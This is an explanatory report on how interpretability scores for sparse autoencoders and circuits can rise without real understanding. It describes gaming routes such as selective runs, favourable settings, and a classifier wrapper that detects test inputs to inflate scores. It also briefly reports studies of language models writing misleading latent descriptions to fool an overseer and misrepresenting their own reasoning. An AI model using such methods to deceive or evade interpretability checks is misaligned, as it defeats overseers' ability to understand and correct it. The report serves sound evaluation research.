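# How Interpretability Scores Can Be Gamed When They Become Reporting Targets

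## What interpretability scores measure and why they get reported

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers choose the training procedure, but the procedure sets the model's internal numbers, and nobody writes down what they mean. After training, researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which properties of the text the model represents and which internal steps turn them into an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and describe its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do.

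Researchers grade interpretability work with numbers, such as the share of a model's performance that an explanation preserves. These scores fit in a table and let researchers rank methods, and people who could not inspect a model themselves can still read them. They therefore also appeal to anyone who wants to show that a model is well understood.

### Activations, latents and circuits

When a model processes the sentence "She flew to Paris", each layer produces one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. In a toy model with vectors of length three, the activation at "Paris" might be (2.1, 0.9, 1.1). In a large model, each vector has thousands of entries.

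Reading such a list one number at a time tends to fail. Single neurons, Barez and colleagues explain, often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer, so no one label fits them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a popular way round the problem. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes

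h = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W and b are learned weights and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. Each entry of h belongs to one latent, which is an entry in the SAE's learned dictionary. The decoder stores one direction per latent and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of those directions:

x̂ = Vh + c.

Training reduces both the squared distance between x and x̂ and a penalty on the total size of h. The penalty drives most latents to zero on any given token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes this basic design; some newer designs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the few largest latents.

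Suppose the toy SAE has five latents and its constant c is zero. On "Paris", the encoder gives the first latent a value of 2, the fourth a value of 1.5, and the other three zero. If the first latent's direction is (1, 0, 0) and the fourth's is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the decoder returns (2.0, 0.9, 1.2), which is close to the original activation but not equal to it. Two latents are active on this token. An SAE's L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of active latents per token over many tokens. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, have between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. Earlier work had found the most interpretable latents in SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200.

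Latents don't have labels after training. To label a latent, researchers collect passages on which it is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. If the latent is active on "Paris", "Nairobi" and "Tokyo", the description might be "names of capital cities". A language model acting as judge then uses the description to predict which passages in a fresh set activate the latent. The auto-interpretability score is the accuracy of those predictions. If the latent is also active on "Toronto", a judge that relies on the description will get that passage wrong, and the score will drop.

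A feature is a property of the input that the model is supposed to represent, such as naming a capital, and a latent may or may not capture it. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly. Its activation must predict the presence of the concept, and strengthening or suppressing the feature must change what the model does. A good written description is evidence only for the first condition.

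Latents concern what a model represents at one point in its computation. A circuit is a proposed explanation of how the computation proceeds, given as a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In the textbook example, a model that has picked up the pattern in the sequence A B C A B should predict C next. Work from 2021, described by Barez and colleagues, traced this prediction in a small two-layer model to a circuit of two attention heads, which are components that move information between token positions. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position holding C also carries information about B. When the model reaches the second B, the other head, called an induction head, matches that B to the copied information, retrieves C and raises its probability.

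To test such a claim, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing each component's output with zero, an average, or its value on some other input. If the model still predicts C about as well as before, the circuit is faithful. The mechanism behind this behaviour is simple in the two-layer model but becomes more complicated in larger models, which have more layers and other kinds of component.

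### Why the scores are indirect

Nobody has a list of the features a real language model represents or the mechanisms it runs, so nobody can count how many of them an SAE or a circuit got right. Karvonen and colleagues say that researchers train SAEs on stand-ins such as sparsity and reconstruction quality because they lack these ground-truth labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits the standard evaluation suite for SAEs, starts from the same problem.

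Circuits have a version of this problem. A model may carry out one behaviour along several redundant paths, and a researcher who finds one has no independent record of the others. The survey by Barez and colleagues gives refusal as an example. Researchers have found a single direction in activation space that can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. This finding is causal, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has located.

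Researchers can build an artificial case with a known answer. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a synthetic model with exactly 16,384 features, all built in by its designers. Anyone who trains an SAE on the model's activations can match each latent to its closest true feature and count how often the two are active together. Chanin uses this comparison to catch bad scores. But the auto-interpretability score cannot be run on the synthetic features, because they have no meaning to describe in human language. Good results on designed data also don't guarantee good results on a model that learned from human text.

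Interpretability researchers use proxies, which differ by method. SAE researchers report reconstruction error and sparsity, while circuit researchers report how much of the model's behaviour a circuit recovers. Barez and colleagues list these differing metrics among the reasons evaluation remains unsettled, along with carefully chosen examples, missing baselines and a habit of checking whether an explanation makes sense to people more often than whether it matches the model. They warn that this last habit rewards explanations for being persuasive.

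### Goodhart's law

A proxy can work well for years while nobody gains much from its value. Economists have long studied what happens when somebody does. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, and Andrew Crockett published a study of whether the quantity of money in the economy predicted changes in output and prices. Their first results suggested quite a stable relationship (*Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, 2018). Governments then tried to use such relationships to guide policy, with poor results. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart concluded that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

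The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's study of audit in British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had put it in nearly the same words a year earlier. Strathern was thinking of examinations, whose results distinguish less between students as good results become expected.

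Strathern's sentence is too sweeping to use as a test, since many targets remain informative. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The test is then whether a particular score still tracks its goal once people optimise for it. This definition does not require bad faith. Someone who sincerely wants the goal, and works hard on the proxy because it is what they can see, may cause the same collapse as someone who cheats.

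Benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, already have this problem. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways a benchmark score can stop reflecting ability: training on public data that contains the test items, selective reporting, and tuning a model to the tastes of the people who rate it. The problem is worse for interpretability scores because they are harder to check. Someone who doubts a coding benchmark can give the model a new programming task and see whether the program runs, but for the reasons above, there is no equally direct way to check whether an SAE has found a model's true features.

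In this report, a reporting target is a score that someone must publish or reach, and who therefore benefits when it is high. A score is gameable if the reporting party can raise it without the improvement in understanding it is supposed to show, whether or not anyone intends this. Calling a score gameable therefore describes the score and the procedure behind it, and does not accuse anyone of misconduct.

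### Who reports the scores

Interpretability scores can become targets in three settings, and the rewards differ.

The best-documented incentive to report these scores is in research. Researchers often propose new SAE designs, most of them small changes to earlier ones, and must give others a reason to adopt them. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics and put the results into a public interface for comparison. According to Chanin, researchers justify each new design with scores of this kind, and later work builds on whichever variant scored best. A researcher with a high score therefore gains publication, users and influence over what the field tries next.

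Developers of large models also publish safety reports, often called system cards, when they release a model. A strong interpretability score in such a report makes it more credible that the developer understands the model well enough to release it. But it can also give readers false confidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that announces "we found no deception circuit" after analyzing 30% of the model's computations. The announcement would be true, but there could still be a deception circuit in the other 70%.

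The third setting is a filing to a regulator or an outside auditor. The reward is most concrete here, because a company whose figures satisfy the reader is found compliant, or at least faces fewer questions and less delay. The company also knows the model, the method and the discarded results far better than the reader does.

Most of the evidence on what happens to these scores when people try to raise them comes from the first setting. It shows that a party could raise a score without a matching gain in understanding. That is a good reason to design filings carefully, but it is not evidence that any company has gamed a score.

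### An invented disclosure

Suppose a developer, about to release a new model, sends its regulator one line of interpretability evidence:

> Loss recovered 97%, auto-interpretability 0.84, circuit faithfulness 0.90.

The developer, the model and the line are invented, but the middle figure is realistic. Chanin scored a real SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, five times with different random seeds, and the auto-interpretability score averaged 0.839.

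The 97% means that when an SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations at some layer, the model kept 97% of the predictive performance it would have lost if those activations were ablated. The 0.84 is the accuracy of a judge model that used written descriptions of a sample of latents to predict whether a latent was active. The 0.90 means that when everything outside a circuit was ablated, the model still showed about 90% of one behaviour on one set of prompts.

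None of the three figures shows that the developer understands roughly 90% of its model, though a hurried official could easily conclude that from the line. Averaging them would make no sense, because each measures a different object. A circuit for one behaviour may be highly faithful even if nobody has examined the model's other behaviours. An SAE may reconstruct activations closely even if its latents correspond to nothing a person would recognise.

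The line also omits the ablation behind the 97%, the sample of latents behind the 0.84 and the prompts behind the 0.90. The developer chose all three, and it wants the release to go ahead.

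## Ways a score can rise while understanding does not

The developer in the hypothetical disclosure could raise its scores in five ways without learning anything more about its model. It could report the best of several noisy runs, choose favourable scoring settings, use test items that give away the answer, optimise the explanation against the score, or alter the model so that it scores well. Only the last is hard to do by accident. The other four occur in ordinary research, often in papers that openly describe the practice.

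Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four variants that help explain why these routes work. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also favors errors that happened to raise it. In the extremal variant, pushing a score to unusual values leads to cases where it no longer tracks the goal. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between score and goal, for instance by changing only the score. In the adversarial variant, a second party with its own aims causes any of the other three.

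### The best of several runs

Many interpretability scores change a little when a researcher repeats the procedure with a new random seed. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness averages 0.85 over many scoring runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. If the developer scores the circuit ten times, the best result will on average be about 0.90, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The circuit is the same in every run, but a reader who sees only the 0.90 cannot tell it from the score of a better circuit.

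Selection is more useful when the runs produce different circuits, since some may really be better than others. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional variant, the metric M is the goal G plus random noise ε. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed, a candidate that scores d above average has an expected true advantage of only

d × var(G) / (var(G) + var(ε)).

If the standard deviation is 0.03 for true quality and 0.04 for noise, true quality accounts for 36% of the variance in scores (0.0009/0.0025). A circuit that scores 0.10 above average is therefore expected to be only 0.036 better than average in true quality. The highest-scoring circuit is still the best choice, but its score overstates how much better it is.

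Under other distributions, selection can stop working. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the outcome depends on the tails of the goal and the error, meaning how often each takes very large values. Choosing top scorers keeps helping when the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail grows heavier, stricter selection becomes useless and then harmful, because the top scorers are increasingly the candidates with the largest errors.

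Choosing real circuits by faithfulness can also go wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each automated discovery method with 30 seeds per task and measured how the resulting circuits performed on held-out prompts. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes performed worse. In one setting, where zeros replaced the ablated components, it performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse among the pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly. Chance doesn't fully explain these errors, because changing the ablation changed how often they occurred with the same circuits.

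Selection can raise a score without anyone intending it. A researcher who reruns a disappointing experiment and keeps the better result has reported the best of two runs. Selection can also be open. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) presents its best circuits "as measured by faithfulness" and also compares its circuits with random ones of the same size.

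### Favourable settings

Anyone who computes a score must choose which latents or prompts to include, what to replace an ablated component with, and how to combine the results. Averaging over many runs removes random variation but not the effect of these choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in auto-interpretability scores to choices in the scoring pipeline.

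A developer can raise a score by changing which latents it includes. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which presents a method for finding features across a model's layers, reports an average interpretability score for 100 latents graded by GPT-4o. It draws them at random from a pool that had already passed two filters, one for how strongly a latent activates and one for the number of contexts. The appendix states this plainly, but the average still describes only the latents that passed. If the invented developer's 0.84 came from the 60% of latents that passed such a filter, and the rest would have averaged 0.50, the average for the whole dictionary would be about 0.70.

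The choice of summary statistic can reverse a comparison between models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. The researchers added edges, the connections between components, to each model's circuit and plotted how faithfulness rose. The area under the curve was 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained model, which suggests that the ordinary model's behaviour is easier to recover. But the ordinary model needed more edges to reach 90% or 95% faithfulness, and at 85% the two models tied. Both readings are correct and the paper reports both, but someone who published only one could choose which model came out ahead.

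Sometimes the setting that gives the better score is also the right one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) discusses two ways of averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's effect is 10 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's effects are 9 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's effect by the model's for each prompt, then averaging the distances from 1, gives an error of 1.05, which looks like total failure. Adding up the effects before dividing gives an error of 0.08. The paper favours the second method for judging circuit discovery, since the large error on the second prompt comes from dividing by a number near zero. Readers therefore need to know why a setting was chosen as well as what it was.

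In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the settings are an additional cause of the score, unrelated to the goal. Someone who tries several settings and keeps the best result makes the regressional effect worse. If a reward leads them to change a setting purely for its effect on the score, this matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

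### Test items that give away the answer

Interpretability tests can contain cues like those in a badly written exam, which a student can pass by noticing that the longest answer is usually right. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts in the data used to evaluate automated interpretability. These shortcuts make it possible to score an explanation without reading it.

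The flaw is in the items, so a party can choose every setting in good faith and still get an inflated score from a cue that nobody planted or knows about. Anyone who uses the same items may benefit, even if their descriptions are useless. This becomes deliberate only when a party finds the cue and builds its judge or its test set around it.

### Optimising the explanation

Someone can also adjust the explanation until the score is high, without changing the model or the scoring procedure. Circuit researchers do this routinely. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of why language models can do arithmetic but fail to check it, started with the 100 highest-ranked edges and added 20 at a time until faithfulness was between 99% and 101%. The final circuit scores about 100% by construction, but the search can show how many edges that took.

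*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines collisions, where one written description fits many latents. Detection scores, a kind of auto-interpretability score, do not penalise collisions. The paper argues that optimising such a score will therefore favour broad phrases. It found a collision rate of 82.1% among descriptions that domain experts had written with full access to the activation data. It predicts that automated descriptions will do at least as badly, but leaves that test to future work.

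The extremal variant matters most here. A score may separate good descriptions from bad ones among those that people normally write, but not among thousands that a program has generated to maximise the score.

### Altering the model: a demonstration from 2023

The clearest deliberate demonstration is *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues. It concerns an older, common kind of explanation that highlights the words that mattered most to a text classifier's decision. The ERASER benchmark scores these highlights by removing words and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence, much as circuit researchers ablate components. Hsia and colleagues pushed these scores close to their limit without changing the classifier's predictions or highlights on ordinary text.

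Let f(x) be the classifier's confidence in its predicted label when it reads the full text x, and let e be the highlighted words. The two grades are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x).

If the highlights contain what the classifier relied on, its confidence should drop sharply when they are removed and stay high when only they remain. Higher is better for both scores here, though the original benchmark gives sufficiency the opposite sign. The two scores sum to f(e) − f(x without e), which cannot exceed 1.

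Hsia and colleagues illustrate the trick with a short film review: "I like this movie. The acting is great." The classifier is 0.7 confident that the review is positive. Removing the highlighted words lowers its confidence to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If removing them lowered it to zero, comprehensiveness would be 0.7, the highest value possible for this review.

Text with its highlighted words removed looks different from ordinary text, and so do the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues trained a second network, the case detector, to tell these two kinds of test input from ordinary text and to recognise which label the highlights supported. They then wrapped the classifier in simple rules. When the detector recognises ordinary text, the original classifier answers as usual. When it recognises highlighted words alone, the wrapper reports a confidence of 1 in the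 matching label. When it recognises text without its highlights, the wrapper reports 0 for that label.

They tried this on Movies, a set of film reviews, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The highlights were the 10% of words ranked highest by the classifier's attention weights, by integrated gradients or by LIME. The last two are standard methods for estimating each word's influence. Comprehensiveness rose as follows.

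| Source of highlights | Movies, before | Movies, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The F1 score, which measures how well the classifier performs its task, stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. Sufficiency rose less, by an average of 0.05 on Movies, because the classifier was already 85.8% confident when it saw only the highlighted words.

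The wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score of even random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any other method scored without it. The paper prints identical figures for random highlights on Movies and BoolQ, which suggests a copying error in one of them, but its appendix shows a similar rise on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, from 0.10 to 0.75.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the wrapper is metric manipulation, a causal effect in which someone sets the score directly without bringing the goal any closer. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades. The manipulation becomes adversarial when someone other than the teacher relies on those grades.

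Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a metric meant to catch highlights that encode the prediction without explaining it. For example, a highlighter could pick out a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. To detect such codes, EVAL-X trains an independent evaluator on randomly masked texts and then uses it to predict the label from the highlights alone. The evaluator should do badly on coded highlights because it has never learned the code.

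Hsia and colleagues got around this by using a code the evaluator had already learned. For each predicted label, they highlighted the words in the text that were most typical of that label in the training data. This required only the classifier's prediction. With ten highlighted words the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to go undetected under their threshold of a 10% drop. With 100 words it matched the classifier. This second trick deliberately optimises the explanation, since the classifier never changed.

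### Gameable and gamed

Hsia and colleagues showed that the metrics could be gamed, but not that anyone had gamed them. A score has been gamed only if the reporting party raised it by one of these routes while knowing that understanding had not improved. A researcher who innocently reports the better of two runs can inflate a score without gaming it.

The score alone rarely distinguishes these cases. A faithfulness of 0.90 looks the same whether it came from one run, from the best of ten or from a circuit enlarged until it passed. To establish that someone gamed the score, an investigator would need records of the runs and settings that person tried, or proof that the scored model was not the one released. Altering a model is the strongest sign of intent when the alteration has no other use, as with the wrapper. But researchers can also alter a model for innocent reasons. For example, some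 have proposed training classifiers on randomly masked text so that the test inputs are no longer unfamiliar, which may also change the score.

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) came closest to a deliberate demonstration of gaming for circuits in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*. They retrained AlexNet, an image classifier, so that a standard circuit discovery method would pick out different components, while the unit under study kept responding to images much as before. The classifier stayed accurate, and the new circuits still looked plausible. The attack worked less well on several circuits at once. It changes which explanation a researcher finds but does not raise a faithfulness score.

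*Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025) studies language models that write misleading descriptions of SAE latents to fool an overseer. Nobody appears to have published a demonstration of deliberately inflating an SAE's reconstruction or sparsity figures, or a circuit's faithfulness, but the literature is so scattered that one could easily go unnoticed.

### When optimising a score is legitimate

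Aiming directly at these scores is sometimes reasonable. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why researchers invent a highlighting method and then report its good score on a metric, when they could search directly for the highlights that score best. If the metric represents quality, the best-scoring explanation should be the best one, and if it doesn't, a high score was poor evidence for the other methods too.

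They tested this with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that remove or add words one at a time, in order of claimed importance, and average the changes in confidence. Their program built a ranking from the most important word down, keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. On short film reviews, it reached a combined score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method, and 0.006 for random rankings.

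To check whether the search had exploited the formula, Zhou and Shah graded the same rankings on four metrics that it had not optimised. The search did best on one, the share of words that must be removed before the classifier changes its decision, with 25.2% against LIME's 28.1% (lower is better). It was competitive but not first on two others. On the fourth, random rankings scored best, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in that metric. The evidence comes mainly from one classifier and one dataset, but it counts against the idea that optimising a score always ruins it as a measure.

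Hsia and colleagues do not regard optimising a metric within the rules as gaming, since benchmarks exist to encourage that effort. For example, lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, required real advances in computer vision. They object to ERASER because people could raise their scores on it without improving anything else. The test for any reporting target is therefore whether raising the score requires improving what it is meant to measure.

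The two papers reached such different results on closely related metrics because they changed different things. Zhou and Shah's search changed only the explanation, while Hsia and colleagues changed how the classifier behaved under the test. A score may therefore be reliable when the reporting party controls only the explanation but unreliable when it also controls the model, as a developer does.

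Recent work on SAEs gives some support to open optimisation. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe latents. The model wrote several candidate descriptions of each latent, and a second model wrote texts to match each description. The researchers measured how strongly those texts activated the latent, then trained the first model to prefer descriptions whose texts activated it over plausible ones whose texts did not. Performance also improved on measures outside the training signal. Very different latents received near-identical descriptions at a rate of 3.74%, compared with 15.92% for the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. On one layer of Gemma-2-27B, however, GPT-5's descriptions better captured the latents' effect on the model's output.

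For detection scores, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* predicts a rise in collisions rather than this drop, but He and colleagues optimised a different score. Their reward discourages vague descriptions such as "technical terms", because texts generated from them tend not to activate the latent, though a detection score may not discourage them.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) examines language models that explain their own answers and learn from a reward model, a network trained to rate responses. These models can solve a task correctly but misrepresent in their explanations how they decided. Giving the reward model information about the decision process reduced the problem, though the researchers tested this in only two controlled settings.

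Ordinary competition can also raise a score without improving understanding, even when nobody is trying to game it. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied ten systems from the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, where a system must answer a question and pick out the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard compares those sentences with a set that human annotators chose. People's ratings of the explanations correlated poorly with the automatic scores, and the scores became less informative the more they were used. Schuff and colleagues call this initial evidence.

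A second metric is only a partial safeguard, because it may share the first one's flaw. Zhou and Shah also tested their search on cases where they had planted the answer. They randomised the labels of the film reviews and inserted telltale words or sentences, so that a classifier could succeed only by relying on the insertions. The search could not optimise for the planted answers because it had no access to them. It found single inserted words perfectly. When whole sentences were inserted, it recovered 92% of the planted words, against LIME's 84%, if only positive reviews contained insertions, but 67%, against LIME's 72%, if positive and negative reviews both did. For explanations in real use, where nobody can plant the answer, Zhou and Shah recommend measuring whether people do a practical task better with the explanation than without it.

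## Checking a reconstruction and sparsity figure

The 97% in the invented disclosure is a loss-recovered score, one of four figures that researchers commonly publish for an SAE. Mean squared error and variance explained compare the reconstruction with the original activation. Loss recovered compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE, and L0 counts the latents used. A developer can raise a loss-recovered score without changing the SAE by comparing the SAE with a worse alternative.

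### The four numbers

Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂. In the toy example, the activation at "Paris" was (2.1, 0.9, 1.1) and the reconstruction was (2.0, 0.9, 1.2), so the squared distance is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02. An error of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, but a nonzero error is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations, which may be many times larger in one layer than in another.

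Variance explained supplies a scale. It compares the SAE with the laziest possible reconstruction, which returns the average activation every time:

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

where E means the average over tokens. If the SAE's mean squared error is 0.02 and activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.10 from their mean, the SAE explains 80% of the variance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use this formula. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, put the variance of the error on top instead, which ignores any error that is the same on every token. An SAE whose reconstructions were all off by one fixed vector would explain 100% of the variance under their version and less under the other. The difference should be small for a well-trained SAE, but the two quantities share a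 name.

Squared error treats a mistake in any direction alike, while the later layers of the model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Loss recovered is meant to capture this. Its ingredient is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Researchers measure the loss three times, and Karvonen and colleagues combine the results as

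loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, H* is the loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations at one layer, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace those activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always returns zeros scores 0%.

### The baseline behind the 97%

Suppose the developer's model has a loss of 3.0 on some test text. The loss rises to 3.2 when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations, and to 10.0 when zeros replace them. Then loss recovered is (3.2 − 10.0)/(3.0 − 10.0), or 97%.

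Now suppose the developer ablates more gently, perhaps by putting the average activation in place of each one, and the loss rises only to 5.0. The same SAE then scores (3.2 − 5.0)/(3.0 − 5.0), or 90%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

loss recovered = 1 − (H* − H_orig) / (H₀ − H_orig).

The score is 100% minus the damage done by the SAE as a percentage of the damage done by the ablation. A more destructive ablation therefore moves every SAE's score closer to 100%, including the scores of bad SAEs.

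| Loss after ablation | Score of an SAE with loss 3.2 | Score of an SAE with loss 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 (zeros) | 97% | 86% |
| 5.0 (milder ablation) | 90% | 50% |

Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. Replacing it with zeros is very destructive because it erases what the model has computed about the text so far. A loss of 10.0 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and almost any reconstruction would do better. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warned that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score highly against this baseline.

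Zero ablation is also a common default, so a developer who reports 97% using it may only be following convention. But the reader can't interpret the percentage without the losses used to calculate it.

The raw increase in loss, here 0.2, does not depend on the ablation, and it can be converted directly into a change in the probability of the correct token. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 5.0%, and a loss of 3.2 to 4.1%, so the reconstruction lowers this probability by about 18%. For the worse SAE in the table, with a loss of 4.0, the typical probability falls to 1.8%, even though its score is 86%.

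Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed expressing the damage as the computing power needed to train a language model from scratch to the same loss. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, reconstructed activations from GPT-4. It scored 98.2% against zero ablation, a figure they gave in a footnote for completeness. But with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

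Both figures describe the same SAE, and the second is much harder to mistake for near-complete understanding. But the second can make the SAE sound worse than it is, because loss falls slowly as training budgets grow, so a modest increase in loss corresponds to a large cut in budget. The conversion also requires knowing how loss falls with budget for that family of models, and outsiders usually don't know this. The raw losses can be reported without that knowledge, and a regulator could ask any developer for them.

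### The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction

A reconstruction figure also means little without its L0. An SAE that can use 200 latents per token can copy an activation more closely than one limited to 20, and Gao and colleagues note that the task becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of entries in the activation. At that point the SAE is replacing one list of numbers with another about as long.

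Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each design at different values of L0 and plot reconstruction against sparsity. If one design reconstructs better than another at every L0, they usually call it the better design. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design cover L0 values from 20 to 200, since many other scores also change with sparsity and results at a single L0 can mislead.

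A larger dictionary also lets an SAE reconstruct more closely at the same L0, so Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare the squared errors of dictionaries of different sizes. In the extreme case they describe, an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct all of them perfectly. That SAE would have the best possible position on the plot but would explain nothing, because it would just be a list of activations.

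The figure also depends on the text used for testing. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and compared them with the general-purpose SAEs in Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance. This may be a gain for studying how a model handles medicine, since the latents no longer have to cover everything else. But if a developer tested a specialised SAE only on its own subject, the high figure would not apply to most of what the model does.

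### How training rewards the wrong dictionary

An SAE with the wrong latents can have better reconstruction and sparsity figures than one with the right latents, which is a more serious problem than the difficulty of reading a reconstruction figure. Training only reduces reconstruction error and latent activity, and researchers have found two situations in which a wrong dictionary does better on these measures.

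The first is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified and named. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a unit vector s, and the word "short" as another unit vector t at right angles to s. The activation at "snake" is s, and the activation at "short" is s + t, because "short" also starts with S.

A person would want a dictionary with one latent for s and one for t. On "short", both latents are active with a value of 1, and the reconstruction is perfect.

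Another dictionary also reconstructs these words perfectly. Its first latent still has direction s, but its encoder subtracts the amount of t in the input. The encoder computes 1 on "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short", so the latent is inactive on "short". The second latent has direction s + t and supplies both directions, so "short" needs one active latent instead of two. The penalty on the total size of the latents' values also falls, from 2 to about 1.41 if all the dictionary's directions have length one. Training therefore pushes toward this dictionary, even though its "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", which starts with S.

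Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four features, one present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, and the SAE's latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present. Given these rates, absorption should lower L0 from 0.40 to 0.35 without worsening reconstruction, which would look like an improvement on a trade-off plot.

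They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead. Its direction matches "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does, but it is about five times as active on that token, so it supplies a similar amount of the missing information. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. Once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating it made no significant difference.

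Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The consequences are mild for spelling but could be serious for safety. A latent that appears to track deception may fail to respond to particular kinds of deception that have their own latents. Someone who read its label and looked at the examples that activate it most strongly would have no reason to suspect this.

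The second situation arises when someone sets L0 too low. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent for two features, and the second feature is present in a quarter of the cases where the first is. If the latent points only at the first feature, it misses the second, and the average squared error is 0.25. If it also includes a quarter of the second feature's direction, it has some error in every case, but the average falls to 0.19. The mixed latent scores better even though it matches neither feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) demonstrates this effect in SAEs whose dictionaries are too small.

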